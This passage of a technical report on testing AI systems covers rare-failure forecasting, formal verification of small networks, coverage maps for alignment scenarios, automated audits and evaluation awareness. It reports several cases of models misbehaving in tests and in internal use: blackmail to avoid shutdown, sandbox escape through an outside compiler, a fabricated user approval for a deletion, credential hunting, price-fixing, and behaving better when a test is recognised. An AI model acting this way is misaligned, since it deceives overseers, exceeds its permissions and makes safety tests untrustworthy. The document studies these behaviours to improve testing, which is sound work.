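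Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then correct for the change. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights. They also found that a failure rate can depend heavily on wording. They estimated that Phi-4, another open model, would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes less than once in a million attempts. When the question was reworded with nearly the same meaning, the rate was 19%.

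*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model behaves in rare, extreme ways, without access to its weights. A program generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, and makes variations of them. If it keeps the most extreme tenth each time, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The researchers used as few as 200 model runs to estimate how often models produced extremely long replies. The program assembles its prompts from randomly chosen pieces of text, so the researchers present the results as a way to compare models, not as failure rates in real use.

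### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in the tests. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model will give a particular bad response, even if it did not do so in the test. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the maximum among many more prompts.

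Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts each have at least a 10⁻⁶ probability of causing a failure, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 each have at least a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent shrinks by a factor of 1.5 when the prompts are ten times rarer. If the pattern continues for two more tenfold steps, the exponent for the riskiest 1 in 100,000 is −4 / 1.5² ≈ −1.78, which is a probability of about 1 in 60. The actual method fits a straight line to the ten highest results after converting them to a suitable logarithmic scale.

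Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a bad response among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the paper's introduction gives 86% within a factor of ten. In most of these experiments, the "bad response" was one exact sentence, whose probability is easy to calculate, but a model could give the same dangerous information in many other ways.

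The test prompts and the prompts in the forecast also came from the same generator, and real prompts are less uniform. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

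A small test set can miss a rare kind of prompt. If a dangerous kind makes up 1 in 1,000 prompts, a test set of 250 has a 78% chance of containing none, while a million prompts after release will contain about 1,000. If the test set contains none, a line fitted to its results describes only the more common kinds.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its rare failures follow the line more closely. On toxic prompts held back from training, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 in a model with 0.6 billion weights. They warn that a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by moving a harmful statement to later in the reply, and recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training. The training also produces a new version of the model, so a developer who adopts it can't count the old version's clean tests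 towards the new one.

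## Proving properties for every input in a region

Even 30,000 clean tests leave room for a failure on 1 input in 10,000. A formal proof about a network rules out failures completely, but only for the inputs and the property that it covers. It establishes a statement of this form:

for every input x in the region R, the output f(x) satisfies the property P

For the sensor component, R could be all pairs of readings between 0 and 5, and P could be that the output never exceeds 2. A program called a verifier tries either to prove that no input in R breaks P or to find one that does, called a counterexample. It may run out of time before doing either.

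### Bounds and splitting

The simplest kind of proof uses interval bounds, which replace each number in the network with a range. Suppose both readings of the two-unit network lie between 0 and 1:

x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) lies between 0 and 1

x2 − x1 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 = max(0, x2 − x1) lies between 0 and 1

y = h1 + h2 lies between 0 and 2

This proves the requirement for these readings, but the true maximum is 1. The bound is loose because the calculation allows both units to reach 1 together, although at most one can be above zero at a time.

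Splitting the region into two cases recovers the true maximum. If x1 is at least x2, then h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 1, so y is at most 1. The other case works the same way, and every pair of readings belongs to one of the two.

Branch-and-bound automates this. The verifier calculates bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits the region, either by dividing an input's range or by treating a unit being on and being off as separate cases. It discards the parts where the new bounds prove the property and splits the others again. Most verifiers also search for counterexamples. With readings from 0 to 5, the bound for the two-unit network is 10 at first and 5 after one split. Further splitting can't bring it down to 2, because readings of 5 and 0 are a counterexample.

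Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits, and the best verifiers get them by using straight-line formulas instead of plain ranges. When both readings lie between 0 and 1, h1 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 is at most (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. Adding the two formulas cancels the readings and leaves 1, so this method finds the true maximum without splitting.

The four-unit network, which has the cap, needs one split. When x1 is higher, the output is the gap minus max(0, gap − 2). The amount subtracted is never less than gap − 2, so the output is never more than 2. The same argument works when x2 is higher, and the two cases together prove the requirement for every possible pair of readings. A verifier that tried every on-off combination of the four units would go through up to 16 cases to reach the same result. (Some researchers use the length of a proof to measure how well someone understands a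 network.)

With n such units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 units is about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of them, since many units stay on or off throughout a small region and need no split. But no known method avoids this growth in the worst case. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test problems that show why. Each network encodes a logic puzzle with up to 100 true-or-false variables, so a verifier that was always fast would also quickly solve a notoriously hard class of puzzles.

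The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network is written, just as MC/DC depends on how code is written. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has fewer units that stay on or stay off throughout the region, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became researchers' standard test case. Its designers had computed the best advice for each encounter and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. This was too large for many aircraft computers, so they trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs that describe the two aircraft's positions, headings and speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the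 system uses the one with the lowest score.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and tried to prove them with Reluplex, an early verifier. One property requires that the network never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching. It covers every such encounter within stated ranges of speed and heading.

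Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. The original attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47, and each failure gives an engineer an exact encounter to examine.

These proofs cover the advice at a single moment. Whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on how they respond and on the advice that follows.

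### What verifiers can settle now

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition between verifiers, best shows what the method can currently do. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that an earlier version of the same program won the previous year and settled 2,575 problems. The two totals do not measure progress, because the organisers expanded the main track from 16 sets of problems to 24 between the competitions.

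| Network | Weights | Property | Settled by the 2026 winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice suits the encounter | 186 of 186 |
| Safety checks for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | A safety condition holds in every state | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Reworded sentences stay in the right class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGGNet-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | Answer survives small changes to pixels | 18 of 18 |
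| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Answer survives small changes to pixels | 123 of 200 |

The 94% depends on the mix of problems, so it is not the chance of success on a new network. Nearly a third of the problems concern the sentence filter, and without them the share falls to 91%. Organisers also removed easy problems in advance from some sets, including the one for the image transformers.

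Difficulty depends on the network's operations and the property being proved, as well as on size. VGGNet-16 has almost 2,000 times as many weights as the image transformers, yet the winner proved the property in all 18 problems that used it. Some of these problems change only one pixel, and the time limits were longer. Transformers are harder partly because they multiply values together and use curved functions, whereas a ReLU network only has units that are on or off. The competition's transformers had two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them so that verifiers could process them. A language model with billions of weights is far beyond what these verifiers can handle.

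Of the networks in the competition, the sentence filter comes closest to handling language. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduce to 30. They reword a sentence in many ways and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The filter, a network with 128 hidden units, must put every point in the box in the same class. It fails to do so for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Even when it succeeds, a point inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the separate language model.

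### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong results from eight of the 13 entrants in 2026, ranging from one for the winner to 955 for a new program called Agate. A late bug had made Agate's counterexamples invalid.

An invalid counterexample does little harm, since the organisers discover the mistake when they run the network on it. A false proof is more dangerous, because they detect it only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. On the image transformers, a verifier called ACT reported that the property held in all 200 problems, while the overall winner could prove only 123. ACT received full marks, but the designers of this set had excluded pictures for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that printed "holds" every time would have scored the same. ACT had ten wrong results on other sets, which is a reason to doubt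 its perfect score here.

Rounding also causes a problem, because many proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while a real computer rounds every result. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. When they accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, the total number of wrong results rose from 62 to 495, because more claimed proofs had a counterexample against them. The 2026 rules no longer let such near misses count against another verifier's proof.

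For certification, a developer would have to qualify a verifier in the same way as a coverage tool. Alternatively, the verifier could write out each proof for a small, separate program to check, so that only the checker needs to be trusted. The competition's organisers describe this kind of proof checking as a long-term goal. It would help with verifiers such as Vibecheck, which came second in 2026 with no recorded errors, and which its makers built in two months using an AI coding tool.

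### Credit towards certification

DO-178C allows proofs to replace some tests, and its formal-methods supplement, DO-333, sets the conditions. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and the developer must justify every assumption. Some tests on the real computer are still necessary.

If proofs replace the tests of a component, structural coverage cannot be measured because there are no test runs. DO-333 instead requires the developer to show that the proofs cover every requirement, that the requirements specify the right output for every input condition, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unexplained parts.

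The sensor component could pass the completeness check, since "output the gap, up to 2" gives the right answer for every pair of readings. The ten ACAS Xu properties could not pass it, because they don't specify the correct advice for most encounters. The original table would be a more complete specification, but the designers built the networks to approximate it, so someone would have to decide how far a network can safely differ from the table.

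EASA calls formal methods promising for showing robustness, but says that in the current state of research they "appear to be limited to local evaluations", which cover only the surroundings of one chosen input. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last, and most of the property types it proposed are local. One requires the prediction to stay stable when between 2 and 16 of the network's several hundred inputs change by 5% to 40%. Several verifiers settled all 62 of the Collins problems, finding that 45 properties held and 17 failed, but even 62 proofs would leave most of the operating domain uncovered.

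EASA's remark fits networks with many inputs but is too broad for networks with only a few. The safety checks in the table have two to six inputs, and their proofs cover every state within stated limits.

EASA also expects developers to use formal methods after training, to confirm that converting a network for the aircraft's computer has preserved its properties. This task is more modest because the trained network serves as the specification. EASA also suggests using verifiers to search for misleading inputs, which developers can then add to the training data.

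### Few tasks have a property to prove

Nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the pictures that contain a runway sign, so researchers usually prove local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every picture close to a given one. For the image transformers, "close" means that each of 3,072 colour values changes by at most one step out of 255. That region contains about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ different pictures, far too many to test individually. But they would all look like the original to a person, and none of them shows the same scene in fog or at night.

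Another set of problems concerns cameras on indoor robots. The winner settled 99 of the 100, but the problems cover only camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns of a tiny fraction of a degree.

Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but many pictures are still left without a proof. One network trained this way for changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was both correct and robust to those changes for 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

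Some researchers get a more meaningful property by putting a second network, which generates the input images, in front of the one being verified. In one example, the verified network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The image-generating network takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has just four inputs, and the researchers can require its steering to stay close to a simple formula. Nine verifiers settled all 60 of these problems, and the property held in 59. The proofs apply only to images that the second network can generate, so they do not cover snow if it never generates images with snow.

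A list of properties may be incomplete even when the properties are easy to write. A new format for the 2026 competition allows properties that compare two runs of a network. One new set has 50 questions in this format, on whether an output of an ACAS Xu network moves consistently in one direction as an input changes. Four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50, so the ten original properties did not rule out every kind of failure. The result does not show how serious these failures are, because Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of how the proposers chose the questions.

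A developer can precisely define narrow properties of a language model's output, such as a maximum length. Properties such as "the summary is accurate" and "the advice does no harm" have no precise definition, so a faster verifier would not help prove them.

### Proofs about ordinary software

Proving properties is much more practical for the ordinary software around a network. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Anthropic's language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such proofs used to take experts years.

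The project took its properties from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input up to a set size causes a crash. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude wrote them for Rocq, an established proof checker, so they can be checked without trusting Claude. It also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

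EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the no-crash guarantee covers only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor and operating system. A library could still return a wrong answer without crashing.

A developer could use the same approach on the code that reads the two sensors, multiplies the readings by the weights and passes on the result. The proof would show that this code doesn't crash on any pair of readings. But the proof would also hold for the two-unit network, which would still break its requirement.

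## Planning test scenarios for general-purpose language models

Collins Aerospace could list every number that goes into its cruise-level network. The runway-sign researchers had a list of conditions, such as weather and distance. The developer of a general-purpose language model has neither kind of list, because the input can be any text in any language, including documents that users paste in.

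The input also grows as a conversation goes on, so testers learn little about the fortieth reply by testing the first. Many models now work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and whatever a tool returns also becomes input. Other companies build products on the model with their own tools and standing instructions (the system prompt). Most of these products don't exist yet when the developer tests the model.

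*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of safety evaluations, points out that the number of test cases multiplies with every dimension a tester adds. Anthropic's researchers accept the same limit for training, writing in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) that they "can't enumerate and train on every possible scenario" in which Claude might misbehave.

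When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. In fictional test scenarios where the model had tools and faced an ethical dilemma, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues now attribute this mostly to the lack of safety training with tools. Whether the model has tools is a yes-or-no condition, so counting the training examples for each case would have revealed the gap.

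### A coverage map

Makers of self-driving cars cannot list every traffic situation either. Some of them use coverage-driven verification, a method that chip designers adopted first. The tester describes situations by a few dimensions, such as weather, road type and the behaviour of other drivers. A program generates random scenarios and runs them in a simulator, and automatic checks flag the failures. The tester counts how often the runs have covered each combination of values, then generates more scenarios where the count is low or the failures cluster. The tester revises the list of dimensions throughout.

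Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026) is the first in a series of posts on applying this method to alignment, the problem of making a model behave as people intend. Its author helped invent the method and works for Foretellix, which sells verification tools to the car industry, so commercial interest may have influenced the argument. The author calls the detailed proposal "a methodology import argument, not a result".

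Foretellix suggests six dimensions for a first map:

- the type of temptation, such as self-preservation, reputation or profit
- the model's role, such as assistant, researcher or chief executive
- what the model knows or believes in the situation
- complicating factors
- the severity of the possible harm
- the principle at stake, taken from the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave

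If each of the six dimensions had five values, there would be 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Running each one 300 times, enough to bound its failure rate at 1% if every run passed, would take about 4.7 million runs. Foretellix therefore starts with two dimensions at a time and picks the other values at random. This resembles pairwise coverage of the sign reader's conditions, except that the tester runs each pair many times. There are 15 ways to choose two dimensions and 25 pairs of values for each, which makes 375 cells. Every run counts towards 15 of them, so 7,500 random runs give each cell about 300.

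The proposal illustrates the resulting report with three cells. The percentages are invented.

| Temptation | Role | Coverage | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit | Chief executive | 23% | 0.5% |
| Self-preservation | Assistant | 100% | 1.1% |
| Reputation | Researcher | 95% | 5.2% |

Coverage is the number of runs completed as a share of the number planned. If the plan was 1,000 runs per cell, the profit cell has had about one failure in its 230 runs, and its true failure rate could be as high as 2.0% (with 95% confidence). The self-preservation cell has had 11 failures in 1,000 runs, so its rate could be as high as 1.8%. The profit cell looks twice as safe, but the evidence for its safety is slightly weaker. A tester who saw only the last column would add the next batch of runs to the self-preservation cell, although the profit cell needs them more.

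### From a failure to a new cell

Foretellix's hardest example is a model that runs a company and, in one or two simulated runs, quietly agrees prices with a competitor. This is realistic, since competing models have already formed price cartels in Vending-Bench 2, a simulated year of running a vending business. The tester first varies the details of the failed runs to find out whether the failure was a fluke or part of a wider area of failures.

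The next step depends on whether the map already had a cell for that area. If it did, the developer knew about the risk but didn't train the model enough to handle it. If it didn't, nobody had thought of price-fixing, and the specification has a gap. Foretellix calls this a spec bug and considers it the more dangerous kind. The tester then writes the missing rule and adds cells for it. This may mean splitting a value, such as profit into short-term and long-term profit, or adding a dimension, such as whether the model works alone or with other models. Anyone with a hunch can also copy the map, add a dimension, run a few hundred scenarios and delete the copy if the scenarios reveal no problems.

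While training Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic staff read transcripts and noticed that some training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. They built a separate test from tasks without that flaw, and every released Claude model they tried looked for credentials in 100% of the tasks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the two models in September. An audit of the training tasks then found that about half of those involving computer use rewarded some kind of cheating or left an opening for it. Anthropic had checked the tasks before training, but with older models that could not find some of the tricks. A scenario checked with an older model may therefore need to be checked again for a stronger one.

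Foretellix advises developers to train on the whole area around a failure rather than on the failed examples. Kutasov and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts that closely resembled the blackmail test and two similar tests. The assistant behaved well in every transcript, yet the training reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. But training close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audit measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

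A different set of training examples, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, produced the same improvement on the test with about 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also scored better on a broad audit.

On a coverage map, the first kind of training would turn a cell from red to green without changing its neighbours. The developer could also no longer use that cell as a warning. EASA's rule that test data must stay separate from training data applies here too, so developers should reserve some cells, and preferably some whole dimensions, for testing only.

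One reader of the proposal doubted that the map would be much use to a company like Anthropic, which tries to give its models a good character, because people don't become more ethical by working through more cases. Foretellix replies that the map is meant only to find out where the character training held and where it didn't, not to teach ethics. This reply is convincing as far as testing goes. An instruction to have a good character includes no rule about price-fixing, so a developer who relies on it has more to discover by testing than one who has written detailed rules.

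A model that can run any company can run a restaurant or a shipping line, and each kind of business has its own conditions, so the map has no fixed set of dimensions. Foretellix has no good answer to this problem. The proposal suggests a separate map for each kind of business, or a map organised by types of harm, but leaves the question open.

### Automated audits before release

Developers already test models on large collections of scenarios, but without a map of this kind. The September system card describes Anthropic's main one, an automated behavioural audit. An investigator model sets up a situation and plays the user, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript.

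The investigators ran about 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by people. An audit earlier in the year used about 1,150 descriptions and 2,300 sessions, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*. The scenarios include attempts at misuse, opportunities for the target model to misbehave unprompted, and routine requests. An investigator can write the target's system prompt, invent tools and their results, or rewind a conversation and try another approach, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. In some sessions the target uses real tools on an isolated computer.

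The judge scores every transcript on several dozen behaviours, such as deceiving the user, ignoring explicit limits or acting without a required approval. These dimensions describe what the model does, whereas Foretellix's describe the situation it is in. The card reports each behaviour as an average over all the sessions, which can hide a kind of situation in which the model behaves badly. If a model scored 10 in 41 sessions of one kind and 1 in the other 4,059, its average would be 1.09. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models. An outside assessor would learn much more from a table of runs and failures by situation.

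Anthropic has also published Petri, a tool that lets others run such audits. The first release, in October 2025, came with 111 scenario descriptions. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more, on subjects such as collusion between models and conflicts between professional duty and ethics, and explains how its developers write them. They begin with a long list of possible behaviours, drawn from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They then write rough descriptions and try them on a few models, sometimes including an older one that misbehaves more readily, to check that the scenario can provoke the behaviour. Finally, they read the transcripts and correct descriptions that the investigator has misunderstood.

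Petri looks for unexpected behaviour across many situations. Once a tester knows which behaviour to measure, a companion tool can generate scenarios for it. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model reads the tester's description of the behaviour and works out what would count as an example.
2. It writes detailed scenarios that might provoke the behaviour.
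3. It plays the user and the tools in each scenario while the target responds.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the tool reports the share that scored at least 7.

Gupta and colleagues used three sets of 100 runs for each combination of model and behaviour. A tester can ask for 50 scenarios and get ten different ones with four variants of each. The number of runs alone therefore does not show how varied the tests were, so a reviewer should also ask for the number of distinct scenarios.

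### Whether the judge and the investigator can be trusted

A person cannot read thousands of long transcripts, so the results depend on the judge model. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean the same order), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Agreement was strongest for clearly good and clearly bad transcripts. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, so the check is evidence that the judge is reliable in general, not that it scores any particular behaviour reliably. The researchers had also adjusted their instructions to suit the two models that agreed best.

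A second check tested whether Bloom could distinguish models secretly instructed to show ten odd habits from ordinary models. It succeeded with nine of the habits. The tenth was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as much. Exercises with planted faults can also test whole teams of auditors.

The choice of investigator model affects the results, as does the choice of judge. For one planted habit, the altered model and the ordinary one differed by about 6 points with most of the investigator models that Gupta and colleagues tried, but by only 1 point with GPT-5. A tester who had used only GPT-5 might have reported that cell as clean. Borderline scenarios also need repeated runs, because the same scenario can end well one time and badly the next.

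Petri 2.0 used models from two companies as investigators and models from three as judges. Anthropic's September audit used Claude Mythos 5 as the judge, and Mythos 5 and a variant of it without safety training as the investigators. All of these models came from the same family as the target, and models from the same family may miss the same problems or score each other leniently. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 as a judge, it gave bad transcripts better scores if told that Claude had written them, but only by 0.1 points out of 10.

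### What the September audit missed

An outside partner found a problem that Anthropic's own tests had missed. The partner had put Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner searched its older records and found that Claude Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rates the incident as minor because the model hid nothing and changed nothing outside the test. It has since added a measure of attempts to escape a sandbox, which the audit had not covered.

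Anthropic also lists seven blind spots of the audit:

| Blind spot | Why the audit may miss problems there |
| --- | --- |
| Realism of scenarios | Invented situations may not unfold as real ones would |
| Realism of sandboxes | Flaws can reveal to the model that it is in a test |
| Very long tasks | A model may go wrong only after many steps |
| Several models together | The investigator plays the other models, perhaps unconvincingly |
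| Languages | Most sessions are in English |
| After a jailbreak | The audit does not look for subtler changes once a user has broken the model's safeguards |
| Impossible tasks | Few scenarios ask for something the model can do only by breaking out |

Most rows of this table could become dimensions. Language, length, number of models and whether the task is possible all have values that a tester can list and count. Anthropic names these gaps but does not publish how many of its sessions fall into each category.

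Before publication, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare the draft card with internal discussions. According to the model's review, the list did not mention that coverage of some rare but serious behaviours was thin. Anthropic answered that no feasible number of sessions could measure behaviours that rare, and that all behavioural testing has this limit.

While monitoring its internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model occasionally got around restrictions. In one case, the model needed a person's explicit approval before deleting some work, and it made up a quotation from the user approving the deletion. Anthropic saw such behaviour in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's outputs. At that rate, 4,100 ordinary sessions with one opportunity each would have only about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one case. Scenarios designed to prompt the behaviour improve the odds,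 but only in situations that someone has thought to test.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had unexpectedly broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. A test plan for agents therefore has to cover what the model can reach from inside the test. Foretellix examines the incident from a verification engineer's point of view.

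Some of the dimensions that test scenarios should vary are hard to guess, even for people who know the model well. Kutasov and colleagues changed only the name of the AI in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved less when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name. A tester who always used the name Claude would have underestimated the rate of misbehaviour in every cell.

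### Scenarios from real use

Real conversations contain conditions that test planners didn't list. OpenAI includes such conditions in its tests by replaying old conversations with a new model. Anthropic starts some audit sessions from real internal sessions, and asks investigators to explore how sessions in which a model did something reckless might have continued. It does this sparingly because the tests can become too closely fitted to one situation, and because a transcript from an older model contains steps the new model might never have taken.

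Long tasks make the second problem worse. If a new model would have chosen another approach at step 3, a test that starts from step 40 of the old model's work puts it in a position it would not have reached. The test can still show how the new model handles another model's mistakes, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the new model would make such mistakes itself.

Developers can also correct the map from real use without replaying anything. Foretellix proposes that they sort live use into the map's cells and compare the counts with the test plan. If a cell has 1% of the tests but 20% of real use, developers should move tests there, and in extreme cases stop the deployment until they have tested that cell enough. Use that fits no cell suggests that the map is missing a value or dimension.

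### When a model recognises the test

These counts are reliable only if the model behaves in a test as it would in use. A model that can distinguish tests from use may behave better in tests, which would make the measured failure rate in every cell too low.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during the audit, and a judge scored whether it treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. It did so in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic does not say how much the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction. Without that, an assessor cannot tell whether to correct the audit's scores a little or a lot.

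A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task. If it holds more widely, a test that the model recognises could understate the failure rate by a factor of about five.

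Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. In Petri 2.0, a second model checks each message from the investigator and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Petri's developers also added background detail to the scenarios and made the temptations less obvious. Together these changes reduced how often Claude models recognised a test by a median of 47%. But some models then overlooked the temptation, which lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour without showing that they would resist a temptation they noticed. Anthropic explains that a later version of Petri has an add-on that runs tests with the real product's system prompt and surrounding software.

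Testers can check this more directly by running the same scenarios with and without signs of testing, as peralice did, and reporting both failure rates for each cell. This adds recognition as a dimension of the map. The method works only as long as the tester can find a version of the scenario that the model treats as real use.

Foretellix expects an arms race here and accepts that coverage maps suit safety problems, where failures come from unusual conditions, better than security problems, where an opponent looks for the weakest point. A 1% failure rate in a cell offers little protection if an attacker can find a failing input and send it every time. A low failure rate also gives little assurance about a model that already has its own aims and hides them from the tester, because it can behave well in every cell it recognises as a test.

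## Using learned features as the units of coverage

A coverage map of scenarios contains only the dimensions that someone has thought of. The concepts that a language model represents internally might supply some of the missing ones. If researchers can identify these concepts, a tester can check which of them the tests have activated. Any concept the tests missed would have a name, such as "tax law" or "polite refusal", unlike most inactive neurons in a large network.

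### Why one neuron serves several concepts

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) sets out the usual explanation, called superposition. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. It gives each concept its own direction, which is a pattern of activity across the neurons. The directions overlap slightly, which causes errors when overlapping concepts occur together, but this is rare enough that the benefit of the extra capacity outweighs the errors.

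Suppose a layer has two units and the model needs to represent three concepts:

| Subject of the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | 0 | 1 |
| Weather | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 0.5, one test about contracts and one about cooking activate both units, so neuron coverage is 100%. If the tester counts concepts instead, coverage is two out of three, because no test mentions the weather.

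### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

In a real model nobody has this table, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder to work out the directions from recorded activity. Its encoder turns the activity x of one layer into a longer list of numbers f, one for each learned feature. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

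W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b_enc and b_dec are constants, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the original activity and the rebuilt version. The second part penalises feature activity so that only a few features are active at a time, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Training usually keeps all the directions the same length, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the directions.

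The autoencoder could rebuild the weather text's activity, (0.7, 0.7), from 0.7 of the contracts direction and 0.7 of the cooking direction, with a penalty of 1.4λ. A separate weather direction rebuilds it equally well with a penalty of λ, so training favours the separate direction. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values in f.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained typical sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The autoencoders turned the 2,304 numbers in one layer into 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time. Another language model usually names each feature by reading texts that activate it. The simplest form of feature coverage is the share of features that at least one test activates.

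### Safety directions in RACC

*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses coverage to judge how thoroughly a set of harmful prompts tests a model's safeguards. It finds its directions with principal component analysis (PCA), an older and simpler method than a sparse autoencoder. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on.

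The researchers run 100 harmful prompts, the calibration set, through the model and record the activity h in a middle layer. They subtract the average activity μ and use PCA to extract 64 directions, v₁ to v₆₄. For a test prompt x, the activation of direction j is:

f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

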